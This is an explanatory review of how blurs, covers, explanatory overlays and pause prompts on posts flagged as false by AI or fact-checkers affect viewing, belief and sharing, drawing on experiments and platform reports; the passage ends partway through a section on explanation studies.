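# Blurring, Explanations and Pause Prompts on Posts Flagged by AI: How They Change Engagement with Misinformation

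## What a flag, a nudge and friction are

Besides deleting a post they judge false, social media companies can blur it until the user taps to see it, lay an explanation over it, or ask users who are about to share it to stop and think. Unlike deletion, these measures let users decide whether to view or share the post. They can put people off a false post, draw people towards it, or make no measurable difference.

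Misinformation means false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Some researchers use the word only for honest mistakes and call deliberate falsehoods disinformation, but the broad sense is common. *The Landscape of User-Centered Misinformation Interventions* (Hartwig, Doell and Reuter, 2024) uses the broad sense in its review of 163 studies of measures that reach the user directly. It divides the response to misinformation into two steps. The first is detecting it, often with machine learning, and the second is deciding what to do with the post.

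### From a score to a screen

Suppose someone posts a photo of a steaming glass with the caption "Salt water kills strep throat in a day. Bin the antibiotics." The claim is false.

When the post goes up, a classifier gives it a score between 0 and 1. A classifier is a program that has learned from many examples that people had already marked as true or false. Say the salt-water post gets 0.91. This means a 91% chance that the post is false or misleading only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that about 91 of every 100 posts with that score turn out to be false.

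The platform sets a threshold, and the system flags posts that score above it. A flag is a judgement, by AI or by people, that a post is false or misleading. This post would be flagged at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.95. Lowering the threshold produces more false flags (flags on true posts) but fewer missed flags (false posts without a flag), so setting it is a policy choice about which mistakes to tolerate.

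At this point the flag is a database entry that users can't see until the interface displays it. The interface can put a cover over the post, which hides it until the user acts. A blur is a cover that leaves rough shapes visible. The interface can also add an explanatory overlay, which is text on or beside the post that gives the verdict, the reason for it or the source of the check. Or it can show a pause prompt, which is a message or question asking the user to think before judging or sharing. A share warning is a pause prompt that asks for confirmation when the user tries to share a flagged post. The platform may also set a different threshold for each display, such as 0.80 for an overlay and 0.95 for a blur, on the view that a harsher display requires a more certain verdict.

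Few experiments run this whole chain. Most start at the display, with posts that the researchers or professional fact-checkers have already judged.

AI can also play a smaller part than in the salt-water example. According to PolitiFact, under Meta's fact-checking partnerships, Meta surfaces posts, and the fact-checkers choose which claims to check, do their own reporting and rate the accuracy. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) explains that automated systems then find duplicates of a debunked claim and immediately apply the label to them. The label on the five-hundredth copy of the salt-water post would then show a fact-checker's verdict, applied by software, and a user might have no way of telling whether a person or a machine had judged the claim.

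### Soft moderation, nudges and friction

Soft moderation means changing how a platform shows a post, or how users can share it, without removing it. A nudge steers behaviour by changing how a screen presents the options, while leaving every option open. Friction is an added step, delay or effort before an action such as viewing or sharing.

These terms overlap considerably. A one-tap blur on the salt-water post is soft moderation, a nudge and friction, while a line of text under the post is only soft moderation and a nudge. An accuracy prompt is a pause prompt that draws attention to accuracy in general. It doesn't require any post to be flagged, so it can be a nudge without moderating any particular post.

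Removal is easy to distinguish from a flag, a nudge or friction because it takes away the option of seeing the post, but demotion is harder. A platform that demotes a post ranks it lower, so fewer people come across it, but anyone who does sees the ordinary post and has no new choice to make. Some writers count demotion as soft moderation because the post stays up. Demotion and labels are also often applied together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Under the partnerships that PolitiFact describes, a false rating led Meta to reduce the post's distribution and to notify people who had shared it or tried to. If shares of such a post then fell, the cause could be the notice or the smaller audience, and platform totals alone cannot separate the two.

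Media-literacy teaching is aimed at the person and usually happens long before they open the app and see a particular post. Hartwig and colleagues therefore left school lectures, training courses and educational games out of their review.

| Measure | Needs a flag on the post? | Can the user still see and share it? | Adds friction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover or blur | Yes | Yes | Yes, before viewing |
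| Explanatory overlay | Yes | Yes | Only if it also hides the post |
| Share warning | Yes | Yes | Yes, before sharing |
| Accuracy prompt | No | Yes | Sometimes, if the user must respond |
| Demotion for falsity | Yes | Yes, after finding it | No |
| Removal for falsity | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Media-literacy lesson | No | Yes | No |

### Where the definitions strain

A cover on the salt-water post that took five clicks to remove would be friction, and it would be soft moderation because the post would still be there, but it is doubtful that it would be a nudge. If 70% of users continued at each click, a one-click cover would let 70% through, and a five-click cover would let through 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The real figure would probably be higher, since people who make it past the second click tend to be determined. Every option would technically remain open, but for most users the result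 would be close to removal. A sensible reading of "leaves every option open" therefore has to require that a nudge be easy to refuse, though no particular number of clicks marks the limit. Whether even an easily refused nudge respects the user's autonomy is a separate dispute.

Satire is a hard case for the definition of a flag. Suppose a joke site writes that salt water cures everything. The claim is false, but whether it should be flagged depends on whether the post misleads the people who see it, not on the writer's intent, because misinformation includes unintended deception. On the joke site it probably misleads nobody, so a flag there would be a false flag. If someone crops the headline, removes the site's name and shares it with a patients' group, a flag may be right. Satire does get passed on as fact. The news agency AFP traced false accusations of voter fraud in New York's mayoral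 election back to satire, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, counts an Instagram post with such claims among those that carried no corrective note.

Suppose a nurse reposts the salt-water picture with the words "This is wrong, and untreated strep can damage the heart." Her post contains the false claim word for word, so a system that searches for copies of the claim may well flag it. But a flag is a judgement on the whole post, and her post is true. The flag would be mistaken, and it would be on the sort of post that a platform should want people to share.

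### Flags about truth and labels about AI

"Flagged by AI" means that a machine checks whether a post is true. This is different from "flagged as AI", which means that someone, or often a machine, checks whether AI made the post.

Platforms have lately put much of their visible effort into labels that show whether a post was made with AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that in November 2026 X showed examples of automated labels stating whether AI had generated a post and how the creator had used AI. The labels also give the reasons for the finding so that creators can contest it, and X can use their feedback to train the system. The labels do not indicate whether the post is accurate.

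*Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Meta's rules of December 2026. Creators must label realistic AI-generated images, video or audio, and Meta demotes unlabelled material of this kind from recommendations when it detects it. Creators can restore a post's eligibility for recommendation by disclosing the use of AI or by asking for a review. The rule penalises only the failure to disclose AI use, so a fabricated video of a doctor recommending salt water would comply if it were properly labelled. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) sums up the policy as allowing realistic AI content as long as it is "labeled as fake". This wording treats AI-generated content as false, an easy mistake that readers of the labels may well make too. AI-generated content can be true, as in an AI-drawn diagram of a correct vaccination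 schedule.

The reverse error, failing to flag a misleading post, matters more for misinformation. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that AI-generated content appeared in 24% of misleading posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube, as judged by professional fact-checkers. Over 83% of the posts with AI-generated content carried no AI label. Even if all of them had been labelled, at least three quarters of the misleading posts on these two platforms would still have no AI label.

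A platform also judges posts against its own rules. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) concerns a 23-second clip that supposedly showed damaged buildings in Haifa in June 2025. It appears to be a clip that independent fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated, but Meta found no breach of its misinformation policy and left it up. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for a new, separate set of rules to help users recognise AI-generated content in its *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026).

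### What the studies measure

Whether a blur or a prompt "works" depends heavily on what the researchers measured. Some measure viewing, and for covers the natural figure is the uncover rate, the share of users shown a cover who remove it to see the post. Others measure engagement, meaning actions on a post such as reactions, comments and shares, though the list of actions differs between studies. Researchers usually measure belief by having users rate accuracy on a scale. They measure intention to share by asking users whether they would share a post, and actual sharing by recording whether they do.

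Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025) reviewed these measures in *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* and found weaknesses in all of them. In studies of intention, participants are typically asked whether they would share an item and can answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", but their answers may not match their real behaviour. Measuring actual sharing avoids that problem but shows little about belief, since a user can stop sharing a claim and still believe it. Accuracy ratings measure belief but show little about sharing.

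Engagement is the easiest of these terms to misread. Zubairu and colleagues note that researchers often treat high engagement with a warning as a success. High engagement with the flagged post would normally count as a failure, so a report of "more engagement" is hard to interpret unless the study specifies what people engaged with. Even comments on the post itself are ambiguous, because a commenter may be correcting the claim, such as a friend writing that salt water does not cure strep.

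Since a measure can suppress true posts along with false ones, many researchers also report discernment:

discernment = rate of sharing true posts − rate of sharing false posts

The same formula works for belief, with the rate of believing in place of the rate of sharing. Suppose users share 30% of the true posts they see and 20% of the false ones, which gives a discernment of 10 points. The platform then adds a prompt before every share, and the rates fall to 15% and 10%. This halves false shares, but it also halves discernment, to 5 points.

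| Invented case | True posts shared | False posts shared | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Prompt before every share | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| Warning that deters only false shares | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Feed that encourages only true shares | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

The same figures could support calling the prompt a success or a failure. How much the lost true shares matter depends on the mix of true and false posts. In a feed of 1,900 true posts and 100 false ones, each shown once, the prompt would prevent 10 false shares but also 285 true ones. That may still be a good trade if the false posts are dangerous enough.

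Discernment alone does not show how often users share false posts. The last two rows of the table both score 20 points, although in the last row users share as many false posts as they did with no measure. The prompt's lower score also does not mean that users became worse at choosing. They still share true posts at one and a half times the rate of false ones, but they share fewer of both. Studies need to report the sharing rates for both true and false posts, since a platform would want to know them.

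### Who supplies truth flags now

Until 2025, flags on Facebook and Instagram usually came from professional fact-checkers. In January of that year, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships, starting in the United States, and use notes written by users instead, according to PBS NewsHour's *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). The switch formally took place in April. X had launched the first large programme of this kind in 2021, and YouTube had added its own in 2024, according to Poynter (2025).

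In a Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes on posts, and a note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. On X, AI contributors now write many of the notes too. Mündges points out that on Meta's platforms each copy of a post needs its own note, and that Meta doesn't rank a post lower for having one. By September 2026, Meta had published more than 50,000 notes from US contributors. In the European Union, where professional fact-checking continues, Meta put fact-check labels on about 49.3 million pieces of content in 2025 alone. Most of that gap is probably due to labels being copied automatically, so it is a poor measure of how many separate claims anyone checked.

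Meta told Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many US posts a day with notes as it did under the old programme. But Mantzarlis found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025. The figure for X was 20.5%. Meta's claim is compatible with the low Instagram figure if volunteers write notes on different posts from the ones professionals choose. Some notes are also not truth flags, as Mantzarlis (2026) says in the title of an article on the US midterms, *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*.

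Meta has not settled its approach outside the United States. It is still evaluating its European practices, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026). In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. Users cannot see any notes yet, and fact-checking is unchanged for now, but Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) quotes a plan for "transitioning" the fact-checkers' programme if the notes work well. TikTok still uses professional fact-checkers. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists 13 fact-checking partners in Europe who rate videos, after which TikTok's own moderators decide whether to remove a video, bar it from recommendations or label it as unverified.

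## Blurring and covering flagged posts

Covering a post is the most forceful way to display a flag without removing the post, whoever supplies the flag. If the platform covers the salt-water post, a user scrolling by sees a grey or blurred panel, and the claim can't influence them unless they click to reveal it. Scrolling past takes no extra effort. The panel also shows a verdict, such as "False Information", which the user may take as advice or resent. The user knows that something is behind the panel but not what it is.

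Hiding a post, showing a verdict on it and requiring a click to view it should all reduce engagement. Hiding it could also increase engagement, because people often want to see what someone has hidden from them. Researchers have mostly found that covering content marked as false turns people away or lowers belief. In studies that blurred distressing images, however, most people uncovered them.

### How much a cover hides

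A full cover is opaque and hides both text and pictures. Researchers with a background in computer security call it an interstitial warning, because it stands between the user and the content. A label that hides nothing is called a contextual warning or a tag. According to *Meaningful Context, a Red Flag, or Both?* (2022), covers suit content that people should avoid seeing, and tags suit disputed claims that users can judge for themselves. The paper also warns that a cover may keep people away but leave them feeling that the platform is "biased" or "punitive".

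A blur falls somewhere in between, and its effect depends largely on what it covers. If the platform blurs only the photo of the steaming glass, users can still read the false caption, "Salt water kills strep throat in a day."

Facebook, Twitter and Reddit had all tested full-page covers by 2021, according to *Warnings That Work* (2021), a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. The post singled out Instagram's "windowshade" screens as particularly thoughtful. Platforms also cover material that nobody has called false. Meta's *Providing context on sensitive or misleading content*, last updated in March 2025, describes warning screens over potentially sensitive posts on Facebook.

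### A blur against a footnote

Gruzd, Mai and Soares (2024), in *To Share or Not to Share*, compared a blur with a plain label in a mock Facebook feed. They showed 1,500 adult Facebook users in Canada 50 posts, laid out like the results of a Facebook search for "Ukraine". Thirty-five posts came from credible news sources, ten were opinions, and five made claims that professional fact-checkers had rated false, such as that Poland intended to annex part of Ukraine. AI was not used to flag the posts. One group saw the false posts without a warning. A second saw a "False Information" footnote under each false post, and a third saw each one covered by a blur with the same verdict on it, which they could remove after acknowledging the warning.

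Participants spent at least ten minutes in the feed and could react, share and comment, so the researchers observed behaviour instead of asking about intentions, though none of the participants' real friends would see what they shared. Gruzd and colleagues measured engagement as reactions and shares on the five false posts. They left out comments because most of them were sarcastic or refuted the claim, and left out "Haha" reactions for the same reason. The count is therefore a reasonable measure of support for the claims, but a worse measure of spread, since a ranking algorithm may well promote a post that people are mocking.

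They also dropped 302 people who had not interacted with any post, true or false, because they couldn't tell whether these people had paid attention to the feed. That left 1,198 people.

| Group | People analysed | Mean interactions with false posts | Rough mean if inactive people count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 369 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Footnote | 406 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Blur | 423 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

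Both measures cut interactions with false posts by about a third. This figure excludes inactive people, and excluding people for what they did after assignment can distort a comparison. The last column roughly recalculates the reduction with them included, assuming that each group started with 500 people, about the number the researchers aimed for. On this assumption, the researchers dropped 131 people from the group with no measure but only 77 from the blur group, which may have made both measures look slightly more effective than they were. The recalculated reduction is closer to a quarter. Chance differences in the groups' starting sizes would change these figures somewhat, but the footnote and the blur would probably still do better than no measure.

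Gruzd and colleagues call the effect small, and their statistic supports this. A person's group explained about 1.2% of the variation in interactions with false posts (η² = .012). This is compatible with a reduction of a third because most people interacted with few or none of the false posts, some interacted many times, and these differences between people were far larger than the difference a label made. A person's total activity in the feed was by far the strongest predictor of interactions with false posts. People who believed the false claims interacted with them more, with or without a warning, and people who trusted fact-checkers interacted less.

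Surprisingly, the blur did no better than the footnote. The difference was 0.02 interactions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.21. Either one could therefore still be better by about 0.2 interactions, which is about two thirds of the effect each had on its own.

One likely reason is that the blur hid only the image or video. People in the blur group could still read the post's text, react to it and share it, as could people who saw a footnote. Both groups also saw the same two-word verdict. If that verdict accounted for most of the effect, hiding a picture would add little. Gruzd and colleagues did not report how many people removed the blur, so it is unclear whether curiosity drew some people to the posts while the warning deterred others. They also compared the groups only on false posts, so the experiment did not measure discernment.

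### Warnings borrowed from browser security

For years, web browsers have covered pages suspected of malware with a full-page red warning that users must click through to continue. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, cite a field study of more than 25 million browser warnings, which protected users from malware and phishing sites roughly 75% to 90% of the time. They wanted to know whether the same design would work for false content.

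In a laboratory study, forty students used Google to look up four facts. For each fact they could use either of two named websites, and the researchers told them to start with the first. For two of the four facts, the first site came with a warning. Half the students saw the warning as a label next to the search result, while the other half saw it as a red page after they clicked the result. To get past the red page, they had to click "Learn more" and then "Continue".

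The students clicked through the label in 33 of 40 encounters and through the cover in 18 of 40. Each figure comes from 20 students who saw the warning twice, so the 40 encounters are not independent. The figures also varied with the question. The cover stopped 13 of 20 students who were looking up the party of Taiwan's premier, but only 9 of 20 who were looking for the name of a missing girl in Barbados.

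Much of the gap between the label and the cover was due to fewer people noticing the label. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 20 students in the label group didn't know they had seen a warning about disinformation, and all 13 had clicked through both times. Everyone in the cover group noticed the cover, but only 12 of those 20 understood what it was about. Seven thought it concerned a virus or some other security threat and hurried back without reading it, so their reason for leaving had nothing to do with false news.

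Kaiser and colleagues proposed three possible explanations for the cover's effect: it informed people, frightened them, or was a nuisance. Some evidence supported the first. Students who understood the warning went to another site in 21 of 38 encounters, compared with 13 of 42 for those who didn't. However, 24 of those 38 encounters involved the cover, compared with 16 of the other 42, so the cover itself may explain part of this difference.

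They followed up with a larger online experiment on 238 American crowdworkers, who looked up facts on a simulated search engine and earned a bonus for correct answers. This time they tested eight warnings, all of them covers. Some had a calm explanation that the site contained false or misleading information. The most extreme had a skull and crossbones on a red background and the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous."

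People clicked through only 16% of the covers. They visited another source in 86% of the rounds with a cover, compared with 19% of the rounds without one. The 86% is largely a result of the low click-through rate. People could submit answers only from an article page, so in the other 84% of cases, where they turned back, they had to open another article to finish the task. People who read the covered page and then chose to check another source can account for only a couple of percentage points.

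The cover's content made very little difference to how often people went to another source. Among liberal participants, the clearest version scored 1.41 for how well people understood it, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the skull scored −1.94. Participants went to another source 87% of the time with the clearest version and 85% of the time with the skull. Kaiser and colleagues found no measurable effect of fear either. They suspected that friction was the main cause and recognised that this would pose a dilemma, because a warning could both inform people and change what they did, with little connection between the two effects.

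This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. For liberal participants, the skull cover was both the least informative and the most frightening. If information and fear both deter people, a comparison between a clear, calm cover and a vague, scary one could show no difference because the two effects offset each other. Kaiser and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of friction, because all eight covers took one click to dismiss.

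The number of clicks needed to pass a cover doesn't explain the results very well, either. Users clicked through the laboratory cover in 45% of encounters, even though it took two clicks, and through the online cover in 16%, though it took only one. The obvious difference is in the alternatives users had. The students were told to begin with a particular site, while the crowdworkers had a page of results that included two others with the answer. How much of a nuisance a cover is depends on what else the user could do, and someone looking for a fact can usually get it from another source. It is less clear what could replace a post from a family member.

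The laboratory cover told anyone who clicked "Learn more" that an automated system had flagged the site, so this is one of the few studies in which people saw an apparent AI verdict on a cover. In fact, the researchers chose the sites themselves, and no AI had judged them. In the online experiment, the covered pages were real news articles that contained the correct answer. The covers were very effective at turning people away from accurate pages, but it is unknown whether they would have turned people away from false ones at a higher rate. Zubairu and colleagues also note that click-through rates do not show whether anyone's attitudes changed.

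### Covers and belief

A cover might also change what people think of a post once they have seen it. Sharevski, Jachim and colleagues (2021), in *Misinformation Warning Labels*, tested this with tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. In January and February 2021, they asked 319 American Twitter users to each rate the accuracy of one tweet. Some saw a misleading tweet that blamed the vaccine for a rare condition that doctors had, at the time, linked only to the virus. Others saw a true tweet with official advice for people who react badly to their first dose. Either tweet could have a tag below it, a cover before it, or no warning. The researchers chose and flagged the tweets themselves, and they measured stated belief.

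On average, people who saw the misleading tweet without a warning rated it "somewhat accurate", while those who saw the cover rated it "not very accurate". A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = .004). The tag made no clear difference (p = .217).

This result and that of Gruzd and colleagues, who found the label as good as the blur, can easily both be right despite the apparent contradiction. Sharevski and colleagues measured belief, and their cover came before the whole tweet, including its text. The plain label may also have been more visible in one study than in the other. A footnote that reads "False Information" is hard to misunderstand, but most of Kaiser's students never took in the label at all, and a label that people overlook will be less effective than almost any cover.

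Sharevski and colleagues compared the cover and the tag each against no warning, and only the cover's effect was statistically significant. This doesn't show that the cover worked better than the tag. With around 50 people per group, the study could have missed a real but smaller effect of the tag.

The same caution applies to the true tweet. Sharevski and colleagues concluded that neither warning reduced its perceived accuracy, and they took this as a sign that people judge an apparently valid tweet by its content. But both effects were close to significance (p = .063 for the tag and .087 for the cover), and the test used one tweet and small groups. A platform worried about wrongly flagging true posts should not be very reassured by these results.

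The cover didn't persuade vaccine sceptics either. People who didn't want the vaccine still tended to rate the covered misleading tweet "somewhat accurate", while people who wanted the vaccine rated the tweet "not very accurate". Prior belief predicted engagement in the Canadian feed too, whichever warning people saw.

### Blurred images that most people open

Covers look useful so far, though sometimes no better than a clear label, but the evidence from Instagram is less encouraging. Instagram's sensitive-content screens blur graphic images and add a short warning. They flag distressing content rather than false content, but they hide the post in the same way as a cover on a false post.

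*Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2023) reports two studies with Instagram users. In one, participants estimated how likely they would be to open a blurred image on Instagram. In the other, participants saw a single blurred image and could click either to uncover it or to go to the "next photo". Between 80% and 85% of participants wanted to uncover the image or did so.

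In that second study, uncovering the image and moving on each took one click, so the screen added almost no friction, and the page had nothing else to look at. A single screened image is also a novelty. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) addressed the novelty by placing many screened images among neutral and pleasant ones. Most people uncovered the first screened image they saw, and many kept uncovering later ones.

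*A nervous wait* (2023) gives detailed figures from the same project. In the study, 263 American Instagram users clicked through a mock feed at their own pace for five minutes. They saw about 62 images on average, including 20 negative ones covered by a screen. The researchers took the images from a standard research set and covered the negative ones themselves, so there was no AI flag in this study either. About 85% of people uncovered the first screened image. The average participant uncovered 71% of the screened images, and 52% of participants uncovered all of them. Only about 5% never saw a negative image.

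If each screen were a separate decision with an 85% chance of uncovering, only about 4% of people would uncover all 20 screens (0.85²⁰). Around half did, so people seem to have settled on a policy, at least for the length of the task. Just over half uncovered everything, and the rest uncovered 39% of the screens on average, so few people were close to the overall average of 71%. On a platform, a cover would therefore give one group of users almost no protection and another group quite a lot.

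Some features of the task probably pushed these numbers up. The researchers told participants to expect questions about the images, which gave them a reason to look. They removed 34 people who said they had uncovered screens because they thought they had to, but others may have felt the same pressure less strongly. Only about a third of participants recalled seeing such a screen on Instagram before, so the screens were new to most of them. It didn't matter which of two official Instagram warnings people read, which suggests that small changes in wording are unlikely to help.

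An uncover rate of 85% means that the blur deterred people only weakly. Without it, everybody who reached the image would have seen it, so the blur reduced viewing from 100% to 85%. The experiments don't show that a blur attracts people. To show that, researchers would need to find that people paid more attention to an image because it had been covered, for instance in a real feed, where users scroll past most uncovered pictures without really looking. Uncovering a post also doesn't mean that a user will like or share it.

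Instagram's screens are meant to help vulnerable users in particular, but the results for this group are discouraging. Bridgland and colleagues measured depression, post-traumatic stress symptoms and general wellbeing. According to Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023), these measures were linked to the wish to uncover the image in the study of intentions, and vulnerable people were no more likely than others to use the screen to avoid the image. Simister and colleagues found that people uncovered screens at similar rates whatever their vulnerabilities.

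Average effects can hide people for whom a cover works very well. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, one person with experience of such content said "I scroll past" to avoid a setback. A participant in *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content* could also scroll past images with a warning, but had learned to do so only in the past year or so and would previously have looked. Interviews like these can't show how common such restraint is, but they suggest that covers help some of the people they were designed for.

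*A nervous wait* describes further experiments in which people became more anxious after seeing the screens, even when they never saw the images underneath. Those who did see the images felt no better for having been warned.

### Why people look

Bridgland and colleagues offered two explanations. One is the forbidden-fruit effect, in which restricting a thing makes it more attractive. The other is the Pandora effect, in which people are drawn to something because the outcome is uncertain and probably unpleasant. If a cover read "Photo of a dog after a road accident", the image would be just as restricted, so the forbidden-fruit effect should remain. But most of the uncertainty would be gone, so the Pandora effect should shrink.

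In *Beyond the blur*, Simister (2024) asked people who had uncovered screened images to rate possible reasons for doing so. They most strongly endorsed wanting information, such as being eager to learn what the image was. Simister then varied how much the screen revealed. People uncovered images most often when the screen gave no hint of the content, as Instagram's does, and least often when it described what was underneath. Uncertainty about the content therefore explains at least part of why people look.

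In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2025), most people uncovered a single screen in an experiment where some screens carried a brief description. Short descriptions did no emotional harm, but detailed ones made people more anxious.

The Independent reported on a study outside the laboratory in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week, recording the trigger warnings they saw and whether they approached or avoided the content. Bridgland, who led the study, again compared such content to forbidden fruit. The diaries are good evidence that young people see these warnings several times a week, but they provide little evidence that the warnings caused them to look, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without a warning.

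### From distressing images to false posts

Users who see a blurred photo marked "False Information" are in much the same position as those who see one marked "sensitive". They know a photo is there, have a one-line label describing it, and can click to see it. If uncertainty drives people to look, it should do so in both cases.

But a "sensitive" warning means that the picture is real and powerful, which can attract people who want to see such pictures, while a "false" warning means that the content is worthless as information. Someone who wants to treat a sore throat has less reason to open a post marked false. Someone curious about what other people are falling for has just as much reason to open it, and someone who distrusts the platform may have more. One of Kaiser's students usually complied with browser warnings, but went back to try to reach the site after realising that this warning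 was about disinformation, not malware. The student disliked being told what they were "allowed to access".

The measured rates are very far apart.

| Source | What was behind the cover | Who made the flag | Alternative to uncovering | Covers opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues, laboratory | News site, marked as disinformation | Researchers | A second named site | 45% |
| Kaiser and colleagues, online | News article, marked false or dangerous | Researchers | Other search results | 16% |
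| Bridgland and colleagues | One image, marked sensitive | Researchers | "Next photo" | 80–85%, including stated wishes |
| *A nervous wait* | About 20 images, marked sensitive | Researchers | Next image | 71% on average |

Rosen (2020), Facebook's head of integrity, reported an even lower figure in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*. When people saw the company's warnings on posts about COVID-19, they went on to view the original content 5% of the time. Facebook displayed these warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, using fact-checkers' verdicts from around 4,000 articles and software that found duplicates.

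That would be an uncover rate of 5%, on real posts with a real audience. Rosen gave no figure for similar posts without a warning, and people scroll past most of their feed anyway. If users would otherwise have opened 20% of these posts, the warnings prevented three quarters of the views, but if they would have opened only 4%, the warnings attracted a few extra. Facebook is also reporting on its own product, though the number isn't implausible for a busy feed.

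The studies in the table differ in nearly every way, so their results don't establish that people are curious about gore and indifferent to falsehood. The image studies paid people to look at pictures and gave them no appealing alternative, while the search studies paid people to find a fact and made other sources available. Those differences alone might produce most of the gap.

Facebook's earlier experience suggests that flagging a post as false can draw people to it. In 2017 the company dropped the red "Disputed" flags it had been putting on false articles. Axios' *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation* (2020) says it did so because more people were clicking on the debunked posts, while Kaiser and colleagues say internal studies had shown the flags to be of limited use. The flags didn't hide anything, so if they did attract clicks, a conspicuous verdict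 must have been enough to do so without blurring.

None of these researchers showed the same post to three groups, with a "false" cover for one, a "sensitive" cover for another and no cover for the third. That experiment would separate curiosity about hidden things from curiosity about horrible ones. Participants would need to be able to scroll past the post in a feed, and the researchers would need to record who uncovered it and what they did next. The researchers could also easily tell half the participants that an AI had flagged the post.

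Simister's remedy for curiosity, describing what the cover hides, is also hard to apply to misinformation. Describing a distressing photo spares people from seeing it. A cover on the salt-water post could read "Claims that salt water cures strep throat", which might well satisfy most people who would otherwise have clicked. But they would have read the claim, so the description would also need to give a convincing reason to disbelieve it.

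## What explanatory overlays say and whom they credit

An explanatory overlay can give users a reason to disbelieve a flagged post, though many overlays give none. In studies, giving a reason generally helps people judge a post correctly, but its effect on sharing is less certain. Who is credited with checking the post usually makes a small difference, which varies by audience.

### Verdict, reason and source

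An overlay on the salt-water post might read:

> This claim is false. Salt water can soothe a sore throat, but it doesn't cure strep, a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. An AI system checked this claim.

An explanatory overlay starts with a one-word verdict, gives the reason in the next sentence, and names the source in the last. A designer can change any of the three without changing the others.

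| Part | Some alternatives |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Disputed"; "Missing context"; "91% likely to be false" |
| Reason | None; "This account has posted false health claims before"; "Our system compares posts with medical databases" |
| Source | None; "Independent fact-checkers"; "Other users"; the platform's name |

"Disputed" is a weaker verdict than "False" because it means only that somebody disagrees. The percentage is accurate only if the classifier is well calibrated.

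The sample overlay gives a reason about the claim, while the alternatives in the table concern the account that posted it and the process behind the verdict. A platform can easily put the same description of its process on every flagged post, but a reason about the claim needs new text each time. Writing that text was slow until large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could draft it in seconds.

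If the overlay names no source, users may guess one. Horne (2024) points out in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* that people may assume an unsigned label comes from the platform.

An overlay may also credit a source that didn't write it. In most of the experiments below, researchers wrote the labels and credited them to AI, which tests how people react to the attribution. In one experiment, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the reasons and the researchers concealed this, which tests how people react to the text itself. Neither design shows how people would respond to a real AI system that checks posts, makes mistakes and is credited by name.

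### Explaining how the check works

Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, tested an explanation of how a verdict was reached. They showed 1,473 American social media users 20 headlines, half of them false, and asked how likely they were to share each one, on a scale from 1 to 6. One group saw no labels. Another saw a label on every false headline, with a verdict credited to a system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary people. The last group saw the same label with a description of how the system worked.

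The AI system named on the labels did not exist. The researchers themselves labelled every false headline and no true ones, and they measured what participants said they intended to do.

Without labels, people rated themselves 0.27 points more likely to share true headlines than false ones. The plain label widened this gap by 0.135 points, and the label with an explanation widened it by 0.217. Both increases were statistically clear, but the difference between them was not. The analysis gave an 11% probability that the explanation added nothing or did harm. Epstein and colleagues write that the explanation "roughly doubled" the effect, but the ratio is about 1.6.

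The explanation's extra benefit may have come from the true headlines, which had no label. On the most natural reading of the statistical model, the plain and explained labels lowered intentions to share false headlines by nearly the same amount (0.155 and 0.161 points), and the explained label did better because people were slightly more willing to share the true ones. Perhaps the description of the system convinced them that it had checked those headlines too. This would be useful if the system caught every false post, but it would backfire if the system missed some.

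The experiment may also have underestimated the value of explanations, because everyone in the plain-label group read a statement about how the system worked before the task began. It therefore compared reading about the system once with being reminded of it on every label.

Explanations did not make people trust the labels more, so if they worked, it probably wasn't by raising trust. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, did find that people trusted notes with context more than bare flags. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts and asked about trust in the fact-checks. But the added context may not explain the whole gain, since readers may also like that other users wrote the notes. These notes were not credited to AI.

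### Explaining why the claim is false

In *MisinfoEval*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) compared reasons about process with reasons about the claim. American crowdworkers saw five headlines in a mock feed and could like, share or flag each one. They first judged the headlines without help, and could then click "Find out more" to open a pop-up with the correct verdict.

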